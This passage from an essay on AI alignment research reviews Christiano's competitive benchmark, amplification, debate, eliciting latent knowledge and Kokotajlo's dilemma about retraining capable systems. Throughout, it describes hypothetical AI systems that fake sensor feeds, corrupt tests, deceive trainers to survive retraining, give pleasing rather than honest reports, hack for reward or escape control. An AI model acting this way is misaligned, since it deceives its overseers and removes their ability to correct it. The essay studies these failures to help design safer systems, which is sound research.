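so the whole chain costs less than twice as much as its largest call. The table compares the two kinds of chain for a final policy of 1,024 bits.

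| Calls in the chain | Evaluations if all policies have 1,024 bits | Evaluations if each overseer is half as long |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,048 | 1,536 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 1,920 |
| 8 | 8,192 | 2,040 |
| 11 | 11,264 | 2,047 |

The benchmark uses 2,048 evaluations, and the full halving chain uses 2,047. But the chain produces only a policy. Adding a full-size call for the world model brings the total to 3,071, about one and a half times the benchmark's.

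This calculation assumes that every evaluation uses the same amount of compute, but consulting an overseer adds to it. Suppose that scoring a policy means running it once and consulting ten copies of an overseer, each of which uses half as much compute as the policy. Each evaluation then uses six times as much compute as running the policy alone. That factor is constant, so it meets the looser target, but a developer in a close race would be unlikely to accept it.

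A more serious doubt is whether any number of copies of a half-length policy can judge what the full-length one is doing, because the longer policy can hold knowledge that the shorter one lacks. Christiano himself thought a solution would more likely avoid anything like amplification.

### Why amplification suits ordinary training better

Ordinary machine learning doesn't need a separate call at every step. It makes many small adjustments to one network, and the current network can help evaluate the next adjustment. Amplification can therefore happen within a single training run, as it did in the puzzle experiments. With Opt, designers have to write the whole scoring program before the call, and Opt returns a finished policy, so there is never a half-trained model that could help with the scoring.

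Wei Dai asked what would stop an adjustment from improving a model at its task while making it worse at judging. Christiano suggested training on both, with perhaps half the weight on the task and half on the questions that come up in judging. He saw two difficulties. The questions change as the model does, and learning both to do the task and to judge it must not be much harder than learning the task alone.

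Opt may also be too weak for amplification. It can answer questions of the form "is there a string that passes this test?", which roughly make up the class computer scientists call NP. Amplification and *debate*, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, can in principle handle questions with more layers, such as whether there is a chess move that leaves a good answer to every possible reply. Christiano agreed that both correspond to something harder than NP, and he did not know whether Opt could do anything like them efficiently.

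There has since been progress on reducing the computation that debate requires. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a 2024 result by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in which the system that makes the argument and the one that checks it both run in *polynomial time*, meaning their running times grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Polynomial time can still be far too slow for Christiano's target. If an aligned method squares the number of steps, a job that takes the benchmark 1,000 steps takes the aligned system a million, and the ratio grows with the size of the job.

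### Everything the policy knows

Christiano hoped to do without the chain by using Opt to find a policy, π⁺, that answers questions with everything known to the benchmark's policy, π. The owner could then ask π⁺ for the best action in a given situation. Its answers would draw on all of π's knowledge about acquiring influence, and it would know enough about human preferences to remain open to correction.

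This would take little extra compute if π⁺ were only slightly more complicated than π. Suppose π⁺ needs 50 extra bits to turn π's knowledge into answers. If each evaluation takes the same compute, finding π⁺ takes 5% more than finding π when π has 1,000 bits, and only 0.005% more when π has a million. This shrinking overhead meets Christiano's stricter target. If the designers have to find π first to define what π⁺ should report, they make three calls instead of two, and the overhead approaches about 50% as π grows.

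π is only a set of instructions that happens to earn reward, so it isn't obvious what it "knows". Christiano roughly defined this as whatever an ideal reasoner would conclude from learning that π earns a high reward. For example, if a greenhouse policy reliably earns reward by turning the heater on early on certain evenings, the reasoner can infer something about the signs of frost.

*Towards formalizing universality*, also by Christiano, tries to make this more exact. People can read beliefs into a program by looking at what it does. For example, they can watch a chess program move, assume that it is trying to win, and infer that it expects Black to win from some position. Let E₂ be the expectations that people read into a program in this way, and E₁ the expectations that a question-answering system states openly. From the viewpoint of an observer with expectations E, the system *dominates*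 the program if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of expectations. In other words, whatever the observer learns about the two, the observer still trusts the system's estimate of X.

Suppose the heating policy behaves as if there were a 70% chance of frost, while the question-answering system gives 20%. If the system dominates the policy, an observer who knows both figures will settle on 20%, because the observer trusts that the system has already taken account of whatever the policy noticed.

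Christiano wanted a system that could do this for any program while being only slightly more powerful than the program. He called this property *ascription universality* and described the definition as preliminary. He thought none of the practical designs he listed would plausibly achieve it without further ideas. Whether a system achieves it also depends on the observer's beliefs, so the engineers who built it might trust its answers while users with different beliefs would have no reason to.

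The reporter that Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered in 2021 serves much the same purpose as π⁺ and could fail in the same way. Christiano's former institute, the Alignment Research Center, is still looking for a way to see what training puts into a model, and hopes to begin by monitoring training and detecting structure as it appears.

### Bad inputs and good policies

The toy problem is easier than real machine learning in one respect, because designers can use Opt to search for an input on which a given policy misbehaves. If inputs are m bits long, the search takes m evaluations instead of 2^m. Opt would even defeat the trick with RSA-2048, which is the product of two 1,024-bit primes. Opt could find one of the primes in 1,024 evaluations, and the adversary could then show the policy the actual factors.

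Opt can't directly find a policy that behaves well on every input, as Buck Shlegeris pointed out in the comments on Christiano's post. To score a policy by its worst input, the scoring program would have to call Opt to find that input, but Opt accepts only ordinary programs, which can't make such calls. Without them, the program might have to try all 2^m inputs to score a single policy.

Shlegeris suggested getting a policy in some other way, using Opt to look for an input on which it misbehaves, and refusing to run it if there is one. In the worst case, the system does nothing, which isn't dangerous but is no more useful than the spreadsheet Christiano had joked about. The designers could add the bad input to the scoring program and try again, but every attempt takes more calls, and the number of calls again grows with the length of the chain.

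The search also needs a program that can recognise misbehaviour. A commenter, Ofer, doubted that anyone could write one that works on a deceptive policy. Christiano replied that the search would catch a policy that wanted to misbehave on some input, and that a policy that wanted to behave well on every input would be no problem. He hoped to get most of the checking program from Opt as well. His argument seems right if the checker is reliable, but a recorded video might fool the checker just as it fools human raters.

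### What a proof of impossibility would show

Christiano said he aimed to find either an alignment method that scales or a clear argument that none exists, so a proof that nobody can align Opt would count as progress. It would show what goes wrong in a simple case, and so what a solution for more complicated cases must look like. It would also help researchers judge whether such results could ever be strong enough to guide decisions or convince a sceptic.

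The proof would not show that aligning machine learning is impossible. Christiano called it only "slightly bad news", because a long series of small adjustments may give designers opportunities that Opt does not. He didn't put too much weight on this possibility, since a single adjustment is very similar to generating some options and picking the best. He would have found it surprising if people could align the adjustments but not the picking.

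A proof might also rule out designs with a small overhead but not those with a larger one. Christiano thought it might be productive to allow a polynomial slowdown, but not to drop competitiveness altogether, which Wei Dai proposed as a first step.

Researchers would learn even less from failing to find a proof that aligned AI is impossible. Such a proof would have to show that every possible design has a flaw, and Wei Dai argued that there may be no short argument for this even if it is true. He compared the problem to cryptography, where people trust a cipher because many capable attackers have failed to break it. Nobody knows how to prove that every cipher above a certain speed must be insecure. Christiano conceded that researchers might not find such an argument, but thought that when a design problem is impossible, there is often an argument that explains why.

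Christiano also proposed an easier target, in which brute force replaces the magic box. The unaligned system then needs 2^n evaluations per search. Someone could build it, though it would be terrible. An aligned rival could be just as slow, and its designers could change how the search works instead of treating it as a black box. Christiano expected this version to be easier to match but still not trivial. If researchers couldn't match even that, he would feel "relatively pessimistic" about aligning machine learning.

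## The case that the benchmark was well chosen

Christiano used the planner, one of a few standard designs he kept in mind, to look for faults in proposed alignment methods. He did not offer it as a forecast. Engineers crash cars into a concrete barrier for a similar reason. Few drivers will ever hit one squarely, but a car that does badly in that test is unlikely to protect anyone in a messier collision.

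Developers also can't yet rule out systems like the planner. Christiano and colleagues accept that people could avoid the danger of faked camera feeds by never building systems that choose plans nobody understands. But they worry that such systems may work very well, which would give someone a strong reason to build one. An alignment method that can match the planner would prepare developers for that case.

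A specific design also makes arguments easier to check. Rohin Shah has doubts about other parts of Christiano's approach, but he is "a big fan" of having a candidate algorithm in mind. He thinks people who reason only from the assumption that an AI is superintelligent tend to get lost. With the planner, a critic can ask who rated the plans, what they saw, and what the world model had learned by then.

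### Ruling out a method with a story

In 2021 Christiano described how he used the benchmark in his research. He would think of a training method and rule it out if he could find a plausible story in which it produces either a system that can't compete with the benchmark or one that is *egregiously misaligned*, meaning that it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it.

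If he couldn't find a failure story, he made the method more precise, which usually made one easier to find. A fully precise method that still had no failure story would be ready to try in practice. If every method he knew had failed, he looked for a new one or rechecked the stories for contradictions. Sometimes he added an assumption about the world, such as the strategy-stealing assumption (roughly, that people can use AI to gain influence as effectively as an unaligned AI could), and threw out the stories that violated it.

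"Plausible" is a low standard here. Christiano thought a planner would probably fake its camera feed eventually, but he was far from certain. The story counted as plausible because he saw no conflict between it and anything he knew.

Christiano set such a strict standard because most alignment methods depend on facts nobody knows yet, such as what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. He and his colleagues feared that a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. A method that works in every plausible case avoids that problem. Looking for one may also be quicker, because it is often easier to think of one way a method could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice.

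One reader objected that this speed was misleading, since a successful method has to survive every failure story, not just one. Christiano replied that researchers could work quickly as long as stories were easy to find, which he expected to be the case for a good while. He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. If he failed, he expected at least to identify some simple situations in which egregious misalignment seems inevitable.

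### Human feedback

The first method to fail was the benchmark's own use of human ratings. Christiano tested the story of the faked camera by making it more specific. In this version, engineers want an AI to design a computing cluster. The AI might corrupt the tests they use to estimate the cluster's speed, perhaps by changing some settings and sending a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Details like these should have exposed any incoherence in the story, but he found no contradiction.

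Human feedback adds no overhead compared with the benchmark, because the benchmark already includes human ratings. The benchmark's failure shows that a safer method needs to add a judge who understands what the planner understands. The owner could avoid adding one by allowing only plans that the raters can follow, but would then lose the plans that no person would have thought of, which are much of the reason to build a planner.

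### Knowledge that no chain of helpers can reach

Amplification tries to provide such a judge by giving the rater many helpers. In 2020 Christiano described *inaccessible information*, a kind of knowledge that the helpers might never reach.

Suppose a model learns to predict what Alice will say. People can check its predictions by listening to her. The model may make them by tracking her thoughts, but nobody can check a claim about those thoughts, and predicting speech doesn't require the model to describe them. Christiano called information accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable facts right would also report it correctly. For example, a model trained to predict events a day ahead might also predict them correctly a month ahead, though he wasn't sure it would.

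The trainers could reward the model for giving consistent, believable answers about Alice's thoughts. The model could earn that reward by putting what it has learned into words, or by giving whichever answer will please its trainers most. Once it can predict its trainers' judgments well enough, the second policy scores at least as well as the first. The second policy may also be simpler, because it needs no extra machinery for describing thoughts.

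The helpers can't necessarily reproduce what training finds. In Christiano's story, an AI watches a great many videos, and training tries many models of physics and keeps one that predicts well. That model can also predict events off screen, such as which program a computer is running. Finding it took far more work than the AI can do when it answers a question, and the intermediate results were too numerous to store, so nobody can divide that work among helpers.

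The helpers could go back to the data, but they might have to read far more of it than training did. Suppose training reads a billion images ten times each, for 10 billion readings. If the helpers must go through all the images once for each of a thousand questions, they need a trillion readings, a hundred times as many. The system is uncompetitive if the owner refuses to rely on predictions that the helpers can't explain, but relying on them lets the planner again use off-screen events to fake the camera feed.

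To show how much hard-to-check knowledge could matter, Christiano imagined a company that makes every decision by running quick tests on things that are easy to measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers would lose patience, and it would get into trouble with regulators. He feared that people who could ask their AI only for checkable facts would be outcompeted just as fast. An AI that serves people well needs to know how well things are really going for them, while a dangerous AI can use almost any long-term goal that it can plan for.

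Christiano concluded that amplification and debate probably couldn't be a scalable solution on their own, though he still thought amplification was by far the best concrete strategy to develop. One reviewer was more pessimistic and suspected an inherent trade-off between safety and performance. If such a trade-off exists, any method of reaching the hidden knowledge would either create a new weakness or reduce performance, and every proposal would eventually fail Christiano's test.

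### Searching only for explanations people can use

Christiano's next idea, *imitative generalization*, was to search from the start for explanations that people can use. His collaborators at OpenAI illustrated it with photographs of dogs. Suppose every husky in the labelled photos stands on snow, but some huskies in a new set are on grass. A network may learn that a photo with a white lower half shows a husky. This rule fits all the labelled photos, but a person would find it much less sensible than "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf".

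The method looks for the explanation z that maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

Here P(z) is how likely people think the explanation is before they see the data, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that people using the explanation would give to the correct label y for photo x. Networks learn to imitate both judgments, so the search can cover far more explanations than people could read.

Suppose the two husky rules fit the labelled photos equally well, each with a base-10 log-likelihood of −20. If people give the fluffy-dog rule a prior probability of 1 in 100 and the white-pixel rule 1 in a million, adding the logarithms of these priors brings the totals to −22 and −26, so the fluffy-dog rule has the higher score. People then use it to label some of the new photos, and another network learns to label the rest as they would.

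This avoids the repeated reading that made amplification take so much work, because once the search has gone through the data and found an explanation, people can use it for any number of questions. The difficulty now is that the explanation has to contain everything an ordinary network could have learned, and it could be enormous if written out in words. For example, a blind person labeling photos from written instructions would need rules for calculating with every pixel. One proposal was to use a neural network as the explanation, with notes on what its parts detect, but nobody knew whether notes could convey everything the network had learned.

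In Christiano's failure story, the best explanation might describe the world only as atoms. In the greenhouse, such an explanation could predict the camera image directly, without mentioning tomatoes. A note saying which atoms make up a tomato plant would make the explanation longer and therefore less probable, without improving its predictions. If the note lowers the prior by 3 points, the total falls from −22 to −25, and the search leaves the note out. The grower would then have an excellent forecast of the image but couldn't use the explanation to ask about the plants.

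Christiano found a contradiction in this story, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that contains that computer. This relieved him briefly, until he found that the problem came back if the AI used a coarser model that was still unfamiliar to people. He admitted that the story was exotic and said he had included it partly to show how far he would stretch "plausible".

### Adding a truthful reporter

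Christiano and colleagues instead let developers train the predictor exactly as in the benchmark, however alien its way of thinking, and add a reporter that answers questions about what the predictor knows. In their problem statement, the benchmark is any network together with its training objective and training algorithm. The new system must take about as much computation to train and run as the benchmark, and must do the original task about as well. It must also never give an answer when it clearly knows a better one.

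This statement covers both the 2018 planner and a system that labels images. In one deliberately silly example, the benchmark is an AI called Cakey, trained to bake delicious cakes, which takes over the world so that people have to give its cakes top marks forever. So by 2021, a researcher could put almost any capable system in the planner's place. That helps the case for using a benchmark, since the method doesn't depend on guessing the right design, but it also makes the planner itself less important.

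ARC's researchers explained in a discussion why they wanted to leave the predictor unchanged. Suppose training the predictor takes 100 units of computation and training the reporter takes 10. Doubling the reporter's computation raises the total from 110 to 120, whereas doubling the predictor's raises it to 210. Forcing the predictor to use human concepts might also make its predictions worse, and a rival who didn't do this would then have the better system.

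Christiano and colleagues use the name *human simulator* for a reporter that only predicts what a viewer would believe, and *direct translator* for one that answers honestly. To find training that favours the translator, they play a game in which a "builder" proposes a strategy and a "breaker" describes a case where it fails. The builder can win the round by showing that the case makes no sense.

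The builder might propose that AI assistants speed up ordinary science until people understand everything the predictor has learned. The breaker replies that training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than doing science. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does. The budget could then run out long before people understand what the predictor has learned.

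Another strategy is to penalise complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, while the translator only has to find a few familiar concepts inside the predictor. But the translator may become more complicated as the predictor grows, and the simulator doesn't. Suppose the simulator always takes a million bits and the translator takes a tenth as many bits as the predictor. With a predictor of a million bits, the translator takes 100,000, so the penalty favours it. With a predictor of 100 million bits, the translator takes 10 million, so the penalty favours the simulator, which is the dishonest reporter.

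Penalising computation looked more promising. The translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, whereas the simulator has to reason from the video as a person would. The breaker replies that this reasoning may be so easy that the simulator still needs less computation. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a set of training questions on which the honest translator needs less. If someone found such a set, the pressure to save computation would push training towards honesty, whereas in the earlier rounds it had only made safety harder to achieve.

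In December 2021 ARC hoped to make significant progress within a year. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case, and a 25% chance of a major advance in the coming year. ARC was still looking for a solution in 2026. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues doesn't rule one out, because it doesn't cover penalties on a reporter's size or computation, which depend on more than the reporter's behaviour.

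### Are the stories too simple?

In many of these failure stories, the predictor reasons only by calculating probabilities in a network of linked variables. Real neural networks are much messier. Christiano replied that powerful models will probably still do some such reasoning, and that he knew of no alignment method that works *because* a model is messy. A bigger and messier model is more likely to have some part that people can understand, but less likely to be understandable throughout. For example, a researcher may find the part of a greenhouse model that detects frost and still not know how the model represents tampering with the camera.

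This seems a good reason to distrust a method that fails in the simple case, but it doesn't show that the method will fail soon. Christiano and colleagues themselves suggest, as a caricature, that a method that breaks at a billion parameters in a tidy model might work until a trillion in a messy one. If the systems that matter most fall within that range, researchers could reject a method that would have worked on those systems.

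The other common complaint is that nobody has defined a "plausible story". Christiano compared this to the early days of modern cryptography, when people had no exact definitions yet and analysed a scheme by telling stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. He conceded that the comparison with theoretical computer science was imperfect, because a theorist can always write out a difficult case in full, while a story about the world always leaves something out.

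Shah thought he could tell much the same story about any method, in which training leaves the AI with some rule of thumb, the AI meets a situation nobody considered, and the rule makes it do something unsafe. Christiano said he would start there too, but would then ask what the rule was and why it led the AI to kill someone. He would keep adding details until he found a contradiction or had to admit the story was plausible enough. Shah answered that he didn't think he could reproduce Christiano's judgment about when to stop.

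People can disagree about what is plausible, which is a real weakness in a test that others are supposed to use. Christiano and colleagues reduce it by counting only clear failures, where the question is about something concrete, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. A reporter meets all three conditions if it says the diamond is still in the room when the predictor's correct forecast relies on the diamond having been replaced with a fake. People can probably agree on cases like this even if they disagree about others.

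Some readers doubted that any method could pass. One objected to Christiano calling egregious misalignment a strange failure, arguing that every known method would produce it by default. Christiano compared it to insecure software. If he wrote a program and it began searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he would feel he had made an avoidable mistake, even if most programmers would have made it too. He admitted that his confidence came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions", and that feasibility was one of his biggest concerns.

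He never thought that theory alone would be enough. It might be possible to show by argument that an aligned system needs only a limited amount of resources beyond what the benchmark uses, but it matters a great deal whether it needs 1.01 times as much or 101 times, and only experiments can settle that. He expected that there would eventually be far more practical work than theory, and thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight would be found.

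### Christiano's verdict in 2026

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano says he thinks his 2016 essay about prosaic AI is a good description of 2026. He expects the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI to be, if anything, smaller than those of the past ten years. The essay predates the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. He quotes a passage suggesting that a large network might reproduce quick human thinking, and that developers could combine this network with simple mechanisms such as memory and attention and train the whole system by reinforcement learning.

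This supports the 2018 benchmark's assumption that familiar methods can produce very capable systems before anyone understands how they work. His account of current models also fits his old worries about reward. He describes a model that tried to hack into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to get reward. He thinks nothing conceptually new has to happen before a smarter model would try to take over the US government for the same reason.

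The verdict is much weaker evidence for the planner. A network with memory and attention, trained by reinforcement learning, might not search through predicted futures, and it needn't have a separate world model or a function that scores imagined videos. A system with none of the planner's components could still fit the 2016 description. Christiano is also grading his own forecast, and in this post he doesn't grade the 2018 design. So the verdict indirectly supports the kind of training the benchmark assumed, but not its particular parts.

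Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before broadly superhuman AI. By "break down" he means that people can't use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He gave this definition in reply to a commenter who pointed out that current models are already misaligned and doubted that any technique now in use could scale further. Christiano answered that existing systems won't take over, and that developers could push current methods much harder than they do. He doesn't think the other 70–80% of cases are safe, because developers may still apply workable methods badly.

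Existing methods include adjusting the training tasks and having one AI monitor another, and it is easy to tell a plausible story in which these fail. Christiano tells one himself, in which models learn to avoid being penalised and eventually escape human control so that they can keep cheating. Yet he thinks these methods will more likely than not remain usable up to broadly superhuman AI. A rejection under the 2021 procedure, based on a plausible failure story, therefore shows that a method can't be relied on in every case, but is weak evidence of how likely it is to fail.

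Christiano presents ARC's work as a backup plan for cases in which ordinary methods fail. He believes that if those methods did fail, people would have months or years, probably not decades, to find something better, and that much of their attention would go to immediate threats. Research done in advance could be valuable even if nobody will probably need it.

He now thinks his 2016 essay concentrated too much on inventing new methods and underrated scientific understanding, which he says should make up the large majority of alignment work. This counts somewhat against the benchmark as a guide to research. It helps people reject proposed methods, but they can't use it to predict how a real network will behave in a situation it wasn't trained on.

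ARC hopes to predict such behaviour by finding detailed explanations of how networks work, and then to use the predictions to train safer ones. The plan depends on networks being not much harder to explain than to train, which Christiano considers less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks it studies. Although its plan has changed, ARC still requires its methods to be competitive, and Christiano says it is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

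## The case that language models replaced the system to be matched

Measuring safe designs against Christiano's planner makes most sense if a careless developer might build one, though he didn't offer it as a forecast. In 2018 that seemed likely enough, because many researchers expected general AI to come from agents that learned by reinforcement in games and other simulated worlds. Between 2020 and 2023, however, the strongest general systems came from training very large networks to predict text. These networks could write programs, summarise reports and answer questions on almost any subject without searching through predicted futures. If developers get general ability this way, a safe design needs to keep up with a language model instead of the planner.

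### Kokotajlo's dilemma

In *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (2019), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo conjectured that the best AI requires the best available algorithms, trained towards the best available objectives on the best available data or environments. He supposed that a system lacking any of these would fall far behind.

In his example, the best method known evolves a population of giant networks in a large collection of video games. One year the networks are about as intelligent as a dog. Two years later they match a chimpanzee, and two years after that a person with an IQ of 80. A developer who wants a safe system could instead train a network from scratch to win debates in front of human judges. But a network trained without the video games would be much worse at finding the truth than one that had played them, and it might not be able to debate complex topics at all.

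The developer could instead train the network on the games first and then retrain it to debate. This keeps the ability, but the network may by then have goals of its own. If it understands that it is being retrained, it has a reason to debate well so that it gets through the retraining with those goals intact. Kokotajlo called such a network a deceptively aligned *mesa-optimizer*. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself plans or searches towards some objective. He concluded that anyone with a competitive safety scheme would have to deliberately create a misaligned system and then find a way to correct it.

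Kokotajlo worried more that safe systems would arrive too late than that they would cost too much. One reader pointed out that training from scratch might be uncompetitive even if the conjecture is false, for example if people have to take part throughout.

The danger of retraining the leading system depends on what kind of system it is. An agent trained for years to win games could easily have acquired goals, and so could the planner. A network trained only to predict text might have none, in which case its developers could retrain it with much less risk.

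### A bet on language

In the comments on *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, Evan Hubinger replied that amplification and debate assume language modelling alone is enough to be competitive. He thought this assumption was probably correct, though people who worked on these methods seldom stated it.

A language model learns by predicting each word of a text from the words before it. For a text of T words, training maximises

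Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs from the first word to the last, and p is the probability that the model gives to the word that actually comes next. Suppose a text reads "after the frost the tomatoes died". A model that gives "died" a probability of 0.5 scores better than one that gives it 0.1. The score doesn't depend on what anyone does after reading the sentence, so nothing in it rewards the model for affecting the world.

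If the leading systems learn this way, then a model that learns to imitate people's written reasoning has almost the same objective as its unsafe rivals, so the developer no longer has to give up the best objective to get a safe one. But Kokotajlo's conjecture still applies to the data. He remarked that a language model would need the whole internet, not just a collection of debates, to reach the leading level.

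Hubinger was optimistic because he thought language contains enough structure to teach a model all the high-level thinking anyone could want. Language may not teach a robot to control its fingers, but he didn't expect that to matter much. If people mainly want their first very advanced system to help them build the next one, it has to think well and explain itself. Another reader found it easier to see how an agent would help, since people could hand it the whole job. Hubinger answered that amplification or debate would turn the language model into an oracle that could answer any question, including how to build the next system.

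Christiano was sceptical that a system could be competitive if it learned only to give high probability to existing text or human demonstrations. Hubinger agreed, but thought *active learning*, in which the system selects the examples for which human labels would be most useful, might make it competitive without reinforcement learning. He also saw a safety benefit in knowing what perfect training would produce. A system that perfectly imitated people who consult other people would behave as those people would, whereas designers may be unable to predict what a perfect reward maximiser would do to earn the most reward.

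John Maxwell, another commenter, went further. He expected progress towards AGI to come from *unsupervised learning*, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, and he dismissed reinforcement learning as a fad with few commercial uses. Kokotajlo replied that one could have said the same about neural networks twenty years earlier, when most commercial AI programs manipulated symbols.

Kokotajlo also suggested how a text predictor might become dangerous. A network might predict what a person will write by simulating that person deciding what to write. The simulated person might eventually realise what was happening and play along until training ended.

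Maxwell pointed out that the post had made a much stronger claim, that competitive schemes *must* create misaligned systems on purpose. Kokotajlo agreed and edited the post to say that the dilemma doesn't arise if the leading kind of AI isn't an agent. He still doubted that prediction would reliably produce non-agents, and thought his examples showed how an agent could help to predict text.

In his next reply, Maxwell distinguished between the claim that an agent inside the network *improves* text prediction and the claim that training might *produce* one by accident. If a developer can prevent such agents only by giving up more than 20% of the model's performance, a careless rival has a real advantage. But if the agent is an accident that contributes nothing to prediction, a careful developer can prevent it without falling behind. Kokotajlo's dilemma depends on the first, stronger claim,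 and his story about the simulated person supports that claim only if simulating people is the best way to predict them.

A later, undated comment quotes the sceptical sentence from Kokotajlo's edit, followed by "Seems to probably be true enough in practice!" Kokotajlo evidently wrote the comment himself, since the writer adds that some doubt was justified, but "not as much doubt as I had". By then he thought that pretrained models probably weren't agents and probably didn't understand their own situation, though this might change at some extreme scale.

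In his correction, he accepted that prediction had turned out fairly safe. That leaves open whether prediction alone can produce the most capable system, which Christiano had doubted.

### Training the agent and its interpreter together

Christiano didn't think amplification and debate had to rely on language. He usually imagined training an agent alongside a question-answerer that "knows everything the agent knows". Every adjustment during training would affect both, so the question-answerer would improve as the agent did.

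He expected worse results from training the agent first and adding the question-answerer afterwards. The question-answerer then couldn't use patterns in the agent's main training, and its answers would be less intelligent than the agent's decisions. People relying on those answers could neither reward the agent properly nor specify which of its actions would be catastrophic.

Kokotajlo asked whether this would be competitive. He asked whether AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II at grandmaster level, would play nearly as well if it had been learning to answer questions at the same time. Christiano thought it probably would if the developers were careful, but said that only experiments could tell. A network that can both play and answer questions would have to be only slightly larger than one that can just play. He thought this reasonably likely, because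 the answers need only draw on what the network already knows. Training would also have to find that network in only slightly more time, which he thought it probably could.

The overhead would depend on the questions. A network that has learned to counter an attack in StarCraft already has most of the concepts needed to explain the counterattack. One commenter guessed that even questions from an unrelated field would slow training by less than a factor of ten, but a slowdown within that limit could still put a company behind in a race. If playing takes 100 units of computation and answering related questions adds 10%, the total is 110, whereas a fivefold slowdown would bring it to 500.

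The same commenter, who was drafting a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought joint training took the "oomph" out of the dilemma. Kokotajlo endorsed the summary but was less confident that joint training would be cheap. He had the impression that developers couldn't just mix tasks from another field into a training process like AlphaStar's and expect it to work. He added that if this is a problem for joint training, it is probably a problem for retraining too, which would make prosaic alignment uncompetitive in general.

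Joint training makes it plausible that the question-answerer can keep up with the agent, but not that it will be honest. It could learn to give whatever answers people would believe, as could the reporter in the 2021 work on eliciting latent knowledge. Another commenter said that designing a scheme that works and remains competitive is about as hard as alignment itself.

### Affordable to train, and good at the job

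In May 2020 Hubinger dealt with competitiveness more systematically. His overview judged each of its 11 proposals separately on training competitiveness, which concerns the cost of training the system, and performance competitiveness, which concerns whether the trained system could do the jobs people want AGI to do.

A design can be easy to train and still perform badly, or the reverse. Suppose a greenhouse computer learns by imitating growers. Their written records already exist, so training takes little effort. But if the growers never turn the heater on at six when the greenhouse is warm, a perfect imitator scores at most 3.4 points on the frosty night, against 4.8 for the planner. A computer that learns by trial and error might reach 4.8, but if it needs a thousand real nights to do so, training takes nearly three years.

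Hubinger's proposal for imitation uses amplification, and a person working with an earlier version of the model occasionally inspects the current one for signs of deception. Hubinger thought that imitating human language, including embedded images and video, would probably be training competitive for tasks that consist mostly of thinking, such as general decision-making, but he didn't expect this for fine motor control. Training could also stall if the models are too opaque to pass inspection. The finished system's performance depends on whether people can divide up every hard task.

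Hubinger's proposal for reinforcement learning puts agents in a simulated world that rewards honesty, cooperation and accepting correction. OpenAI's experiments with agents playing hide and seek are an example of work in this direction. People then check the result with tools that reveal what is happening inside the network. Hubinger feared that training would take much more computation than language modelling, because the agent has to generate its own data by acting and learns little from each attempt. The features that make the world reward good behaviour could also make it harder to simulate.

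But if only reinforcement learning can produce powerful systems, it doesn't matter that language modelling is cheaper. Hubinger considered this an open question, and noted that a system might also become an agent by imitating people, who are agents. How well the finished system performed would depend on whether its designers could build a world that rewards everything they want from it, including good decisions, good answers and the ability to learn.

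Hubinger already treats language modelling as the less expensive alternative. Elsewhere in the overview, he cites the success of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as a reason to expect that training powerful predictors will be competitive. The planner's likely advantage was in performance, since it could find plans that no person would have thought of. Evidence that prediction is an efficient way to train therefore doesn't show that the finished predictor would match or beat a good planner.

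### The reference system of 2022

By 2022, people writing about the risks of advanced AI had a different system in mind. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann 2024; first version September 2022) assumes that developers make AGI in two stages. They first pretrain one large network on text and possibly other data by having it predict parts of the data from the rest. They then tune it by *model-free* reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy directly in response to reward, without trying out plans in a world model. The network trains on a wide range of computer tasks, with a reward function learned from human feedback.

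The setup combines parts of the methods used to build systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, though the paper assumes a far more capable system. The setup keeps the learned reward function from Christiano's 2018 design but changes most of the rest.

| | The 2018 planner | The 2022 reference system |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the world | A separate model that predicts observations | Whatever the network learned in pretraining |
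| What people judge | Predicted futures | What the system has already done or written |
| How it chooses an action | Searches through possible plans | The policy chooses directly |
| Where training starts | From the system's own history | From a large body of existing data |

Ngo and colleagues expected a similar analysis to apply to systems that plan with a world model, but left those systems outside the paper's scope. They use a planner only as an illustration, imagining a policy that predicts the results of its plans with one learned model and evaluates them with another. If the evaluations are systematically wrong, better predictions can make the policy more dangerous, because it pursues the wrong goal more competently. This policy is a simple version of the 2018 benchmark, but they use it to explain a danger in a different kind of system.

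Several of the old worries carried over. Language models tuned on human feedback often exploited flaws in their learned reward functions, producing text that scored very highly but that human raters thought was bad. They also had some knowledge of their own situation. A version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of the questions that Ngo and colleagues asked it about matters such as a model's architecture and training. This doesn't contradict Kokotajlo's correction, which was about models that had only been pretrained, because GPT-4 had also been tuned. A model that can answer such questions doesn't necessarily use that knowledge when nobody asks.

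A language model might also plan without a separate search program. Ngo and colleagues count a policy as planning towards goals if it represents possible outcomes, predicts which actions lead to them, and consistently chooses actions that lead to the outcomes it favours. One network could do all of this internally. They said that how far existing networks do this is an important open question.

### How the second plan worked out

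The companies that made the first widely used chatbots did roughly what Kokotajlo had warned against. They trained the most capable network they could and then retrained it to behave well. This went better than he had feared, most likely because the first stage had produced a predictor rather than a game player with its own goals.

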